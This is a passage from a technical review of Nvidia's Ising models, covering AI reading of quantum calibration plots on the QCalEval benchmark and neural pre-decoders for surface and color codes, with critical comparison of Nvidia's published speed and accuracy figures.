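Fine-tuning barely changed how well the model described plots, which the untuned Qwen already did well. The largest gains were in judging fits (37.8 points), classifying outcomes (27.2) and diagnosing faults (24.7). The base model could evidently detect a plot's features but lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret them. Ising did better than much larger general models at these tasks, although Gemini remained clearly ahead at extracting numbers.

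Ising's overall lead over Gemini is small. On diagnosis, Ising gave 183 correct answers (75.3%) and Gemini gave 173 (71.2%), a gap that could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. Ising's lead in classifying outcomes, 163 to 139, is more convincing. The launch post puts the overall lead at 3.27%, which is more precise than 243 samples can support.

The most worrying errors are false reports of success, because an agent may save a bad setting and build later steps on it. A false report of failure only wastes time on another measurement. When a plot showed that settings needed adjusting, the models classified it as expected behaviour 61% of the time. False reports of success made up 85% of the wrong diagnoses.

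DRAG calibration adjusts the shape of a pulse to keep the qubit from leaking into states other than 0 and 1. In a successful experiment, two fitted lines cross at the best setting. In one of the paper's examples, the points were scattered at random, and the two nearly flat lines crossed by accident. GPT-5.4 correctly called the fit unreliable, but when asked separately for the setting and the diagnosis, it gave the accidental crossing as the setting and reported success. Reading the plot was supposed to prevent this kind of error. In 24 of the 87 scenario types, every general-purpose model classified fewer than 10% of outcomes correctly. These included Rabi oscillations that were too fast and Ramsey plots with beating.

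### Labelled examples reverse the ranking

A laboratory usually has old plots with known outcomes and can show the model some of them along with the new one. Cao and colleagues tested this on 236 samples, using the three questions where examples seemed most likely to help. For diagnosis, the model received one labelled plot for each possible outcome. The table also includes Ising Calibration 1.5, whose scores come from its model card, NVIDIA's *ising-calibration-1.5-31b* (2026).

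| Model | Diagnosis without examples | Diagnosis with examples | Implications with examples | Parameters with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5 | 89.4 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, untuned | 62.1 | 86.0 | 80.6 | 76.9 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 71.7 | 85.0 |
| Ising Calibration 1 | 75.3 | 42.4 | 31.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untuned | 50.6 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 64.4 |

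All seven closed models improved on all three questions. Ising Calibration 1 did much worse, with its diagnosis score falling from 75.3 to 42.4. The problem apparently came from Qwen. In a separate diagnosis test, the untuned Qwen model scored 23.8 without examples, 46.6 with one and 19.6 with five, and larger Qwen models followed the same pattern. The first phase of Ising's training included 23,800 questions with examples, but it did not fix the problem.

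When Ising launched, a laboratory with labelled plots would therefore have got better diagnoses from Gemini or Claude. If it wanted to keep its data in-house, it could have used Google's open model Gemma 4. Ising had a clear use mainly where no suitable examples were available.

Nvidia addressed the problem in version 1.5, released on 20 July 2026, by replacing Qwen with Gemma. Nvidia reports that the new version is 87% better than its predecessor when given examples. That gain came from the change of base model. Averaged over the three questions, version 1.5 scores 81.2 with examples, the same as untuned Gemma. Fine-tuning made Gemma better at extracting parameters but worse at explaining what a result implies. Without examples, fine-tuning raised Gemma's mean by 5.7 points to 74.5, about the same as Ising Calibration 1.

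Smaller models can do much of the same work. *RiverONE* (Ma, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 72.5 for a model with 4.6 billion parameters, which also scored slightly higher than Ising Calibration 1 on diagnosis. A compressed version with almost the same mean answered in 0.8 seconds on a consumer graphics card, while Ising took 13 seconds on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. But the RiverONE team generated 4,326 of its training examples from QCalEval's images, so the model's scores are weak evidence of how it would handle new plots. FriendliAI's copy of the model card, *Ising Calibration 1.5 31B NVFP4*, gives the compressed version of Ising 1.5 a mean of 71.0 without examples. That is 3.5 points below the uncompressed version, a larger gap than the first Ising model's lead over Gemini.

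### Limits of the benchmark

Nvidia, whose model leads QCalEval's main table, created the benchmark with partners that include the quantum-computer makers IQM and Infleqtion. It has published the questions and scoring scripts, and outsiders have started to use them. *RIZZ* (2026), which proposes a way to improve AI agents without retraining their models, used the benchmark as a stress test, with Ising running on the team's own GPUs. But Ising's training data resembles the test data, and publishing the scripts doesn't change that. Nvidia designed its simulators to imitate the formats of its partners' plots, and those partners also contributed to the benchmark. Ising could score lower on results from a laboratory that plots them differently.

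The comparison also dates quickly. Nvidia's public leaderboard covers models available in April 2026. At launch, Nvidia said on its product page that Ising Calibration outperformed all other models. By July, it claimed only that version 1.5 beat all open models and was competitive with leading closed ones, naming Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

Those two models also have successors. On Chartography, a test of specialist charts reported in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, GPT 5.6 Sol scores 45%, GPT 6 Astra 71% and Gemini 4 71.6%. The charts include medical survival curves and engineers' frequency-response plots, so the scores don't carry over directly to quantum calibration. But the skills overlap, and the 26-point gain between the two OpenAI models makes it likely that the best general models of late 2026 read calibration plots better than those Nvidia tested in April.

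A more basic limit is that QCalEval tests models on single results, without a running machine. If an agent needed ten correct diagnoses in a row, and each had an independent 75% chance of being right, it would succeed only about 6% of the time. A real agent could do much better, because it can repeat measurements and catch mistakes later. Failures are also more common in QCalEval than on a well-behaved chip. The benchmark score therefore can't predict how often an agent would calibrate a processor successfully.

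The model card for version 1.5 makes more cautious claims than the product page, which advertises an agent that can "fully automate QPU calibration". According to the card, the model has only the plot to work from, without the raw data or any other information about the experiment. It may misclassify rare or ambiguous results, and qualified experts should review its output before anyone acts on it. The card also lists function calling, the standard way for a model to operate other software, as unsupported.

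### Does calibration fall from days to hours?

Nvidia says in its press release that automating calibration with Ising cuts the time from days to hours. The launch post describes the workflow but gives no calibration times or gate fidelities, and the QCalEval paper measures only how well models read plots. Direct evidence would come from a closed-loop test in which an agent tunes a real processor and researchers compare its time and gate quality with those of human experts.

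The most detailed test of this kind used a different model. Xu and colleagues, a team based mainly in Beijing, gave control of a 112-qubit superconducting processor to the coding agent Claude Code, running on their fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6, which is closely related to Ising's original base model. They had first turned the methods of experienced engineers into reusable decision trees. An expert supervised every step on a single-qubit device, then helped only with unfamiliar errors on a 16-qubit device. On the 112-qubit processor, the agent made the decisions alone.

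The agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits in 4.7 hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours, or two to three working days. In a direct comparison on 16 randomly chosen qubits, the agent took 0.6 hours and the expert took 3.8. Their results agreed within measurement uncertainty on 14 of them. This supports a reduction from days to hours, at least for this kind of work. The team attributes the speed-up mainly to the agent's ability to run without breaks and to diagnose anomalies in less than a second. The agent's rules for accepting a result were largely numerical, such as the R² threshold, so the experiment is better evidence for automation in general than for reading plots.

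The agent's calibration was also less thorough than the expert's. In the full run, the qubits kept their phase for a median of 7.9 microseconds after the agent's calibration, compared with 14.4 after the expert's. The expert had tuned each qubit to the frequency where magnetic noise affects it least, but the agent stopped near that point. Xu and colleagues describe this as a different choice of operating point rather than a defect in the chip, but choosing a good operating point is part of calibration. The run covered only single qubits, leaving two-qubit gates for future work, and its main results are coherence times rather than gate fidelities.

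Ising's speed could become a bottleneck in a run of this size. At 13 seconds per plot, reading one plot for each of six measurements on 112 qubits would take about 2.4 hours if the model processed them one at a time. Newer GPUs and parallel processing would shorten this considerably. But a better model would not speed up the wiring checks, which included reconnecting cables by hand and took 1.2 hours, a quarter of the Beijing run.

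Q-CTRL's 21-qubit calibration, described earlier, is the best example of a result that includes both time and fidelity, but it did not use Ising. Atom Computing's agent uses Ising, but its reported 15-fold gain may not refer to speed.

Two-qubit gates are a harder test because they have higher error rates. k-agents found settings for one such gate in three hours. *High-Precision Calibration Workflow Achieves Above 99.9% CZ Gate Fidelity* (2026) describes a predefined workflow that readjusted six pairs of qubits every half hour. Over nine hours, average gate errors were lower than in a similar period without recalibration, and the least stable qubits benefited most. A language model may add little to such routine maintenance, where the right measurements are already known, but it has more to offer when a new chip behaves unexpectedly and someone has to work out why.

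## How does Ising Decoding find errors?

Ising Decoding splits the search for errors between a small neural network, called the pre-decoder, and a conventional global decoder. Pre-decoders existed before Ising. *TCBP-JOBS* cites several earlier ones, and Christopher Chamberland, who led Nvidia's work on the surface-code models, published one in 2023. In the Ising paper, Chamberland and colleagues credit their gains mainly to better training labels and to running the network on Nvidia's newest GPUs.

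### Two decoders, one answer

Both decoders work on detection events, the places where a check's result changes from the previous round. A single bit flip inside the patch produces two detection events. A row of adjacent flips also produces only two, one at each end, because every check in between borders two flipped qubits, so its parity stays the same.

PyMatching, the global decoder Nvidia mainly uses for surface codes, infers the errors from these endpoints. It connects each event to another event or to the edge of the patch, choosing the set of connections with the lowest total weight. More likely errors have lower weights. This method is called minimum-weight perfect matching.

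Suppose five checks, A to E, lie in a line with one data qubit between each check and the next. If the first three of these four qubits flip, they produce detection events at A and D.

1. The pre-decoder receives the events from a whole block of rounds and predicts which errors caused them. Say it finds the flips on the first two qubits and misses the third.
2. The software calculates which events those two flips would have caused, namely A and C. It combines them with the measured events by exclusive-or (⊕), which keeps whatever appears in one set but not in both. A cancels, and C and D remain.
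3. PyMatching receives this thinner syndrome, joins C to D and flips the third qubit.
4. Each decoder reports one bit. The value of the logical qubit is the parity of a line of data qubits running across the patch, and the bit records whether that decoder's corrections flipped an odd number of qubits on the line. If only the second qubit lies on it, the pre-decoder reports 1 and PyMatching reports 0. The exclusive-or of the two is 1, so the control computer flips the final reading. If both had reported 1, the two flips would have cancelled.

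A faulty measurement leaves a different trace. The check reads wrongly in one round and correctly in the next, so its result changes twice, and two events appear at the same place in consecutive rounds. The pre-decoder predicts these errors as well. For round k, the events that go on to the global decoder are

residual(k) = measured(k) ⊕ s(k) ⊕ m(k) ⊕ m(k − 1),

where s(k) stands for the events that the predicted data-qubit flips would cause, and m(k) for the measurements that the network considers wrong in that round.

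The exclusive-or makes many wrong predictions harmless. If the network had also flipped the fourth qubit by mistake, the remaining events would be C and E. PyMatching would join them by flipping the third and fourth qubits, and the two flips on the fourth would cancel. Mistakes that leave a long chain are more dangerous. Chamberland and colleagues found that nearly all the leftover errors that led to a logical failure formed strings covering more than half the width of the patch. A decoder that looks for the smallest correction flips the qubits in the shorter remaining gap, which completes the logical error. A better global decoder of this kind can't correct these errors, so the pre-decoder's quality limits the whole pipeline.

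Nvidia's demonstration software runs the network on a GPU and a pool of PyMatching decoders on a conventional processor, according to the company's *AI Predecoder with CUDA-Q Realtime*. Users can replace PyMatching with another surface-code decoder because the residual syndrome has the same format as the original.

### Why fewer events save time

Matching time depends on the density of detection events, s, which is the number of events divided by the number of check results in the block. Chamberland and colleagues say that in theory the time is proportional to s³, so halving the density would cut the time to an eighth. Union-find, a faster but usually less accurate global decoder, takes time proportional to s. In practice, PyMatching's time rises less steeply than s³. When the team doubled the physical error rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, which roughly doubles the density, PyMatching's time per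 round grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, depending on the size of the patch.

The neural network takes the same time whether the syndrome is nearly empty or crowded, because it performs the same multiplications at every position. The full pipeline is therefore faster than the global decoder alone when

T_pre + T_transfer + T_global(s′) < T_global(s),

where T_pre is the network's running time, T_transfer is the extra time for passing data between the two decoders, and s′ is the density after pre-decoding. In other words, the network and the transfer together must cost less than the matching time they save. *QuantiSpect* (2026), which describes another convolutional pre-decoder for surface codes, gives much the same condition without the transfer term. Chamberland and colleagues also leave the transfer out of their totals, since they estimate that it would be negligible over NVQLink.

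A low error rate p affects the time saved by pre-decoding in two opposing ways. A chain of k errors occurs with a probability roughly proportional to p^k, so at low p nearly all chains are short and the network can remove a larger share of the errors. But there are also fewer events, and matching is already quick. The second effect usually matters more, so pre-decoding saves the most time on large patches with high error rates and can slow down decoding on small patches.

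### The network and its window

Each position in the network's space-time grid holds four numbers, called channels, and the output has the same shape as the input. In the table, a bit check detects bit flips and a phase check detects phase flips.

| Channel | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | detection events from phase checks | phase flips on data qubits |
| 2 | detection events from bit checks | bit flips on data qubits |
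| 3 | where the phase checks are, and their size | misread phase checks |
| 4 | where the bit checks are, and their size | misread bit checks |

The grid has one position per data qubit, so the software assigns each check to one of the qubits it touches. A check on four qubits has size 1, and a check on two qubits at the edge of the patch has size 0.5. The network uses these values to locate the edges, where events follow different statistics. The values also mark the start and end of an experiment. If the logical qubit starts in 0, for example, the first phase checks give random results that the decoder can't compare with anything, so the software sets channel 3 to zero in that round.

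A convolutional layer calculates each new value from a small cube of neighbouring positions. In Ising the cube is three positions wide in each direction, so each filter in the first layer multiplies 108 numbers (27 positions with four channels each) by its weights and adds the results. The layer has 128 filters, and each slides over the whole grid. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results after they pass through a simple nonlinear function, which lets the network represent more than weighted sums. The smaller model, Fast, has four layers, and about 97% of its parameters are in the middle two. The last layer reduces the 128 channels to four, which the software turns into a probability for each possible error. These predictions are an intermediate result, and NVIDIA's *Ising-Decoder-SurfaceCode-1-Fast Overview* (2026) states that the model's output "alone is not a logical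 correction".

The receptive field, R, is the width of the region that can influence one output value. For layers with filters of width k₁, k₂ and so on,

R = 1 + Σ(kᵢ − 1).

Each layer of width 3 adds one position on each side. Fast's four layers therefore reach four positions in every direction, which gives a receptive field of R = 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. Accurate, the larger model, has six layers and a receptive field of 1 + 6 × 2 = 13. The same limits apply in time, so Fast uses up to four earlier and four later rounds to correct a given round, and has to wait for the later ones to arrive.

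Wider filters also enlarge the receptive field. Four layers of width 5 reach 17 positions, but each filter covers 125 positions instead of the 27 covered by a filter of width 3. Chamberland and colleagues tried this and found that adding more layers of width 3 gave a better balance of speed and accuracy.

### From a small patch to a large one

Nvidia trained Fast on nine rounds of a distance-9 patch, and Accurate on 13 rounds of a distance-13 patch. Both run on larger patches without retraining because a convolution applies the same weights at every position. A larger grid requires more calculations but no new parameters. A distance-31 patch over 31 rounds has about 41 times as many grid positions as Fast's training blocks.

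Reusing the weights works because the inside of a surface code looks the same everywhere, so the same errors leave the same patterns near the centre of a large patch as near the centre of a small one. *Fully convolutional 3D neural network decoders for surface codes* (Gicev, Hollenberg and Usman, 2025) had already described a decoder that uses three-dimensional convolutions to exploit this symmetry. The method is less suited to codes with less regular layouts. Quantum Computing Report, covering an outside test of Ising, attributes the network's effectiveness on surface codes to the match between its receptive field and the codes' regular structure.

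The best training patch was exactly as wide as the network's receptive field. Larger patches brought no improvement, and the network generalised less well when trained on smaller ones. On a distance-31 patch, a network with a receptive field of 9 cannot, in general, fully correct an error chain longer than that field, so the global decoder has to deal with what is left.

Working locally also helps when logical qubits interact. In lattice surgery, a common way of performing gates between surface-code patches, the machine temporarily merges neighbouring patches into a much larger one. Chamberland and colleagues expect some merged patches to be equivalent to patches of distance well over 100. One decoder could not process such a large patch fast enough, so the control system would have to use the parallel windows described earlier across space as well as time.

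The windows have to match where they meet, which requires knowing the corrections near their borders. A pre-decoder produces corrections for individual qubits and measurements throughout the block. Google's neural decoder AlphaQubit 2 predicts only whether the logical qubit has flipped, and Nvidia's team argues that it is unclear how to divide a large merged patch among decoders of that type. This argument still rests on design, because the surface-code models handle only stored logical qubits. An Ising decoder for lattice surgery would need additional input channels.

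### How Nvidia labels the training data

All the training data comes from simulations. The software places random faults in the check circuit and tracks their effects, so the errors in each example are known exactly. NVIDIA says it trained Fast on 6.3 billion examples, deleting each after use. The simulations used a physical error rate of 0.6%, just below the threshold, because the network learns more from examples with more errors. Chamberland and colleagues suspect this choice made the small model less accurate at lower error rates.

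The label for each grid position must show whether a data qubit flipped and whether a check gave a false reading. Copying the simulated faults directly into the labels works badly for three reasons.

Some faults, such as a faulty gate between a data qubit and a check qubit, can both flip the data qubit and spoil the measurement. To separate these effects, the software runs the faults through one round and records the check results. It then runs only the errors that remain on the data qubits through another round, without new faults, and compares the two sets of results. A data qubit that was already flipped when the first round began gives the same results both times. A misread check gives a different result the second time because the measurement error is gone. The exclusive-or of the two sets therefore marks exactly the false readings.

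The labels must also be placed in the right round. During a round, each data qubit interacts with its neighbouring checks one after another. If the qubit flips after the last interaction, no check can detect the flip until the next round. Labelling the flip in the current round would train the network to correct an error before any check could detect it. On real data, this early correction would create a new pair of events that resembles a measurement error. Nvidia's software instead treats such a fault as an error present at the start of the next round. It also splits faults that combine a bit flip and a phase flip, since the two parts may become detectable in different rounds.

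Finally, different errors can be equivalent. Bit flips on all four data qubits around a phase check leave the logical state unchanged, so two flips on the left side of that check have the same effect as two on the right, and three flips have the same effect as one on the remaining qubit. If the labels used two equivalent versions at random, a well-trained network would give each about a 50% probability, and rounding could apply both corrections or neither, leaving the error in place. Nvidia's software reduces each error to as few flips as possible, then uses a fixed rule to choose between versions with the same number of flips. For example, it always puts a vertical pair of bit flips on the right side of the check. Because a change around one check can affect the next, the software repeats the procedure until the labels stop changing.

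A similar rule covers consecutive rounds. If a qubit flips in one round and flips back in the next, and the neighbouring checks misread the first flip, the checks show nothing. Adding this invisible combination to a label doesn't change the syndrome, so the software adds it wherever that makes the label simpler. The team also wrote a version of the rule for pairs of flips but got better results without it.

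### Learning the noise from the syndrome

PyMatching requires an estimate of how likely each error is. Chamberland and colleagues give an error of probability P the weight −log P. With natural logarithms, one error of probability 0.1% has a weight of 6.9 and two separate errors of probability 1% have a combined weight of 9.2, so the decoder selects the single error over the pair. On real hardware these probabilities are hard to measure, and they drift, as calibration settings do. The syndrome contains information about them, because a faulty type of gate produces its characteristic patterns more often.

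Nvidia's paper therefore describes another neural network, which estimates the noise from syndromes alone. The network represents the noise as 25 probabilities. Fifteen are for the errors that a two-qubit gate can cause, six are for errors on waiting qubits, and two each are for errors in preparing and measuring the check qubits.

The network takes two consecutive rounds from the middle of an experiment, where the start and end have no influence. Convolutional layers detect local patterns, and the network averages their outputs over the whole patch, leaving 128 numbers that reflect how often different patterns occur. A few more layers convert these into estimates of the 25 probabilities. One pair of rounds contains little information about rare errors, so the network combines estimates from thousands of samples.

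Fixed formulas then turn the estimates into matching weights. Several independent faults can produce the same pair of detection events, and the pair appears only if an odd number of them occur. For two faults with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the chance is

P₁ + P₂ − 2P₁P₂.

With probabilities of 1% and 2%, this comes to 2.96%. Any surface code of distance 5 or more has only 18 types of these connections for each kind of check, so the same network works at all those distances. The training compares the resulting connection probabilities with the true ones rather than scoring the 25 estimates directly, because different sets of estimates can lead to the same weights. The network also estimates how often one fault causes two connections together. The correlated version of PyMatching uses these estimates to adjust its weights after a first attempt, then matches again.

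In simulations, the estimated weights worked almost as well as the true ones with uncorrelated PyMatching, and slightly better than the true ones with the correlated version, whose two-step method is only approximate. The team did not test the network on drifting hardware. Estimating the noise from syndromes that a pre-decoder had already thinned did not help, even though pre-decoding changes their statistics, probably because the long strings described above lead to a logical failure under almost any reasonable weights. The noise network is therefore more promising for setting up a global decoder that works alone, or for giving a pre-decoder more realistic training data.

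### What changes for color codes

A color code can perform all Clifford gates transversally, which means acting on each physical qubit individually so that errors don't spread between them. Some of these gates need elaborate procedures in a surface code. Lattice surgery is also simpler in a color code. The usual layout is a triangle filled with hexagons in three colours, with no two neighbouring hexagons the same colour. Each hexagon has a bit check and a phase check, and both act on the six data qubits at its corners.

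This layout also makes decoding harder. A data qubit inside the triangle belongs to three hexagons, so one bit flip produces three detection events instead of two, and a decoder cannot simply join events in pairs. Chromobius, the global decoder in this pipeline, handles this by applying matching to parts of the problem. It is slower than matching on a surface code and makes poorer use of the code's distance. *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for color codes* (Olle, Chamberland and colleagues, 2026) gives Chromobius's logical error rate as roughly proportional to p^(3d/7), compared with p^((d+1)/2) for an ideal decoder. At distance 31, the exponents are about 13 and 16.

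This helps explain why color codes need more qubits for storage. A color-code patch is smaller than a surface-code patch of the same distance (73 physical qubits at distance 7, compared with 97), but the color code needs a larger distance to reach the same logical error rate. A better decoder reduces the extra distance needed. Because Chromobius relies on matching, it also runs faster when there are fewer detection events, so it pairs well with a pre-decoder.

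The color-code model differs mainly in data preparation. A convolution needs a rectangular grid, so the software rearranges the triangle into a grid with d columns and d + (d − 1)/2 rows, or 13 columns and 19 rows at distance 13. According to NVIDIA's *Ising-Decoder-ColorCode-1-Fast Overview* (2026), the model accepts a grid of the wrong shape without warning and returns meaningless predictions.

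The labels required a new correction because the check circuit measures both checks of a hexagon at once and adjusts the data qubits according to the results. If three of the six qubits already have bit flips, this adjustment can move the flips to the other three, which is an equivalent error. Simply comparing the two rounds would then count six new flips even though no new fault had occurred. Olle and colleagues prevent this by calculating the adjustment only from faults in the current round.

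The rules for choosing among equivalent errors changed too. Three flips on a hexagon can be arranged in 20 ways, which form 10 equivalent pairs, and the software keeps one from each pair. The team had to select these carefully because some choices would make the software move errors from hexagon to hexagon forever. The team also dropped the surface-code rule for simplifying errors across consecutive rounds because it made the color-code model worse.

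The network also has a different structure, with 512 channels between its main blocks. Each block reduces them to 128 before the three-dimensional convolution and expands them again afterwards. The reducing and expanding layers have width 1, so the receptive field remains 13. This network has 2.9 million parameters, compared with 7.1 million for the largest plain network in the paper, and it made fewer logical errors in most of the tests at a physical error rate of 0.3%. Nvidia released it under the name "Fast", but it took longer to run than any of the plain networks whose times the team reported.

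## Is Ising Decoding faster and more accurate than other decoders?

At launch, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had measured its decoder as 2.5 times faster and three times more accurate than PyMatching, meaning that its logical error rate was lower by a factor of three. The two figures come from different models on patches of different sizes. According to Nvidia's launch post, the smaller model, Fast, was 2.5 times faster on a distance-13 patch but lowered the logical error rate only 1.11-fold. The larger model, Accurate, lowered it threefold on a distance-31 patch. Both models' results assume a physical error rate of 0.3%. Tom's Hardware also mentions ten times less training data, but PyMatching doesn't learn from data, so that comparison must be with another decoder.

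### Two sets of figures for the same models

Nvidia's product page gives separate figures for each model at distance 13 and a physical error rate of 0.3%. In the same month, Nvidia's decoding team published a paper with much lower figures for the same two models at the same distance and error rate. The numbers below compare PyMatching alone with PyMatching run after an Ising model, and a value below 1 means adding the model made the result worse.

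| Model | Speed, product page | Speed, April paper | Accuracy, product page | Accuracy, April paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Accurate | 2.3 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 1.32 |

In the paper, PyMatching alone took 3.38 microseconds per round. When Fast ran first, PyMatching took only 1.32 microseconds, but Fast itself added 2.40, so the two together were slower than PyMatching alone.

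Nvidia's launch post, product page and model card for Fast don't explain the difference, but the test settings may explain part of it. The paper timed a single block of 13 rounds, which is too little work to keep a large GPU busy. Fast took only 26% longer to process a distance-21 block than a distance-13 block, though the larger block has more than four times as many grid positions. Two distance-13 blocks together took no longer than one. The launch post describes a run of 104 rounds for Accurate (possibly a misprint for 10⁴), and a longer run makes better use of the GPU. Interpolating between the paper's block sizes suggests that processing 104 rounds in one pass would cut the Accurate pipeline's time from 4.5 to about 2 microseconds per round, compared with the 2.33 reported in the launch post.

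The baseline also changed. If 2.33 microseconds is a 2.25-fold speed-up, PyMatching alone must have taken about 5.2 microseconds per round, compared with 3.38 in the paper. Against the paper's baseline, the speed-up would be about 1.45-fold. A different noise model could explain the slower baseline, since noisier measurements cause more detection events, which slow PyMatching down. The product page mentions SI1000, a noise model that imitates superconducting hardware by making measurements fail more often than gates, while the paper gives gates, measurements and waiting qubits similar error rates. This difference might also explain the gap in accuracy, but Nvidia has not confirmed it.

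In its model card for Fast, Nvidia makes a third claim, that the model reduces logical error rates at least twofold, and up to fourfold at distance 31. The paper reports Fast's accuracy for twelve combinations of distance and error rate, and the largest improvement is 1.44-fold. The card's numbers look more like those of the largest of the paper's five basic designs, a network with 7.1 million parameters that was not one of the two models Nvidia released at launch.

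### Larger patches and noisier qubits

On a distance-21 patch with a physical error rate of 0.6%, PyMatching alone takes 29.95 microseconds per round. The Fast model takes 1.87 microseconds and leaves a sparser syndrome, which PyMatching decodes in 11.30, for a total of 13.17 microseconds and a 2.27-fold speed-up. A superconducting chip produces a round about every microsecond, so the ratio f from the backlog calculation falls from 30 to 13, still far above the limit of 1. The control system would still have to divide the syndrome among many decoders working in parallel.

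The April paper's results for both released models depend heavily on the setting. The times are for PyMatching alone, and an asterisk marks an extrapolated value.

| Distance | Physical error rate | PyMatching, microseconds per round | Speed with Fast | Accuracy with Fast | Speed with Accurate | Accuracy with Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.3% | 3.38 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
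| 13 | 0.6% | 9.97 | 1.83 | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.76 |
| 21 | 0.3% | 13.41 | 1.88 | 0.70 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 21 | 0.6% | 29.95 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 2.28 |
| 31 | 0.3% | 28.78 | 1.98 | 1.37* | 1.97 | 3.02* |
| 31 | 0.6% | 91.06 | 2.75 | 1.44 | 3.42 | 3.21 |

As expected, the speed-up grows with distance and error rate, but it is limited by the time PyMatching takes to process what remains. Even if Fast took no time, the speed-up in the last row would be only 3.0.

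Accuracy is less consistent. At a 0.6% error rate, both models improve on PyMatching at every distance. At 0.3%, Fast improves accuracy on small patches but reduces it on large ones. Its improvement factor falls from 1.43 at distance 5 to 0.70 at distance 21, where it produces 43% more logical errors than PyMatching alone. Nvidia's team describes this as slight underperformance and expects training on lower error rates to help. For now, a laboratory with good qubits and a large patch would get faster but less reliable answers from Fast.

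The largest gains therefore appear where the code itself barely works. The paper gives an approximate formula for the logical error rate with uncorrelated PyMatching,

logical error rate ≈ 0.0194 d (117 p)^((d+1)/2).

At a physical error rate of 0.6%, a distance-31 patch of 1,921 physical qubits still has a logical error rate of about 0.2%, twice the failure rate of a good physical gate today. Nvidia's team argues that early error-corrected machines will have fairly high error rates and need distances of 21 or more, which would suit a pre-decoder. That argument is plausible at a physical error rate of 0.3%, but nobody would build a large machine to run at 0.6%.

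The threefold accuracy figure from the launch is uncertain. At distance 31 and 0.3%, the formula gives a logical error rate of about three in 100 million, so comparing two decoders directly would take billions of simulated runs. The team extrapolated instead, and the results don't fit the measured trend. Fast's improvement factor falls steadily up to distance 21, then nearly doubles in the extrapolation to distance 31, while Accurate's jumps from 1.31 to 3.02. The result at 0.6% is more reliable because it was measured. Accurate is 3.42 times faster and 3.21 times more accurate there, so one model does beat both launch figures in a single setting, although the pipeline takes 26.6 microseconds per round.

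Better decoding is valuable mainly because it can save qubits. At a physical error rate of 0.3%, increasing the code distance from 29 to 31 lowers the logical error rate by a factor of about 2.7. A decoder that was really three times more accurate would therefore let designers use distance 29 instead of 31, saving 240 of the 1,921 qubits. At 0.1%, the same increase in distance lowers the logical error rate by a factor of nearly eight, so the same decoder improvement saves fewer qubits.

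Nvidia's team uses this kind of calculation to defend a quicker version of Fast, which replaces one mathematical function in the network with a simpler one. At distance 31 and 0.6%, this reduces the network's time from 2.61 to 2.14 microseconds per round, but the improvement factor drops from 1.44 to 0.85. For a target of one error in ten billion and a physical error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a distance of 21, and the logical error rate could be 4.4 times worse before the patch had to grow to distance 23. By the same formula, a decoder would have to be about 1.8 times better than PyMatching for distance 19 to be enough.

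The timing method favours Ising in some respects. The networks ran on a GB300, one of Nvidia's top data-centre GPUs, while PyMatching ran on one conventional processor, so only Ising had the help of an expensive extra chip. The times leave out data transfer, and they are averages, which can hide the occasional slow answer that holds up a program. The launch post's most striking number, 0.11 microseconds per round for Fast with 13 GPUs, is a projection. The corresponding figure in the paper covers only the neural network, not the time PyMatching needs afterwards, and excludes delays between the stages of parallel decoding.

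All these figures come from simulations in which a patch only stores a logical qubit. The networks were trained and tested on errors from the same noise model, whereas a real processor's noise drifts, differs from qubit to qubit and includes occasional bursts. The results therefore measure how well the networks learned the simulated noise, and their accuracy on a real chip or during logical gates could be quite different.

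### The harder comparison, with correlated PyMatching

The launch figures use the uncorrelated version of PyMatching, which handles bit flips and phase flips as separate problems even though one fault can cause both. The correlated version accounts for these links by matching twice. It makes fewer logical errors but takes two to five times as long in Nvidia's measurements.

When the team ran its first five networks, including Fast and Accurate, before correlated PyMatching, the combination made more logical errors than correlated PyMatching alone, mainly because the networks leave long strings of errors behind. The team therefore trained a network with 42.6 million parameters, 47 times as many as Fast, and a receptive field of 17. With this network, the pipeline makes fewer logical errors than correlated PyMatching at distances 5, 9 and 13, at every physical error rate tested between 0.1%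 and 0.8%. From distance 17 upwards it makes slightly more, and the gap widens as the physical error rate falls. The team suggests adding layers, then training a smaller network to imitate the large one so that the extra accuracy doesn't slow decoding too much.

The pipeline's speed relative to correlated PyMatching improves with distance, while its accuracy advantage disappears. At distance 13 and 0.3%, it takes about 50% longer than correlated PyMatching alone. At distance 31, it is 2.2 times faster at 0.3% and 3.5 times faster at 0.6%, but no longer more accurate. Among the settings for which Nvidia gives total times, the large network is both faster and more accurate only at distance 13 and 0.6%, where it is 1.38 times faster.

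A smaller network does better near the threshold. At 0.6%, the 7.1-million-parameter network followed by *uncorrelated* PyMatching is both faster and more accurate than correlated PyMatching alone from distance 13 upwards. At distance 13 it takes 6.7 microseconds per round instead of 21.5, and at distance 31 it takes 30 instead of 271. This is good evidence that a pre-decoder can replace a slower, more thorough decoder when the syndrome contains many detection events.

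The speed hardly matters on slower hardware. A neutral-atom machine produces about one round per millisecond. Correlated PyMatching takes 133 microseconds per round at distance 31 and 0.3%, so on average it could keep up with a patch of that size without a GPU. Adding Fast or Accurate in front of it would only raise the logical error rate.

### What "347 times better" means for color codes

Nvidia's announcement of the July release reports much larger gains. It says that the color-code model lowers the logical error rate 347.7-fold and runs 7.3 times faster than Chromobius alone at distance 31 and a physical error rate of 0.3%. Here both figures are for the same model and setting. *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for color codes* reports that Chromobius alone takes 577 microseconds per round. With the pre-decoder, the network takes 14.4 microseconds and Chromobius then takes 64.3,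 for a total of about 79.

The improvement is this large partly because Chromobius makes poor use of the code's distance, with an exponent of about 0.43d instead of the ideal 0.5d. Nvidia's networks recover much of this loss. For the largest plain network in the paper, the fitted exponent is about 0.49d. A small gain in the exponent has a large effect at high distances, as the results for the released model at 0.3% show:

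| Distance | Reduction in logical error rate compared with Chromobius |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8-fold |
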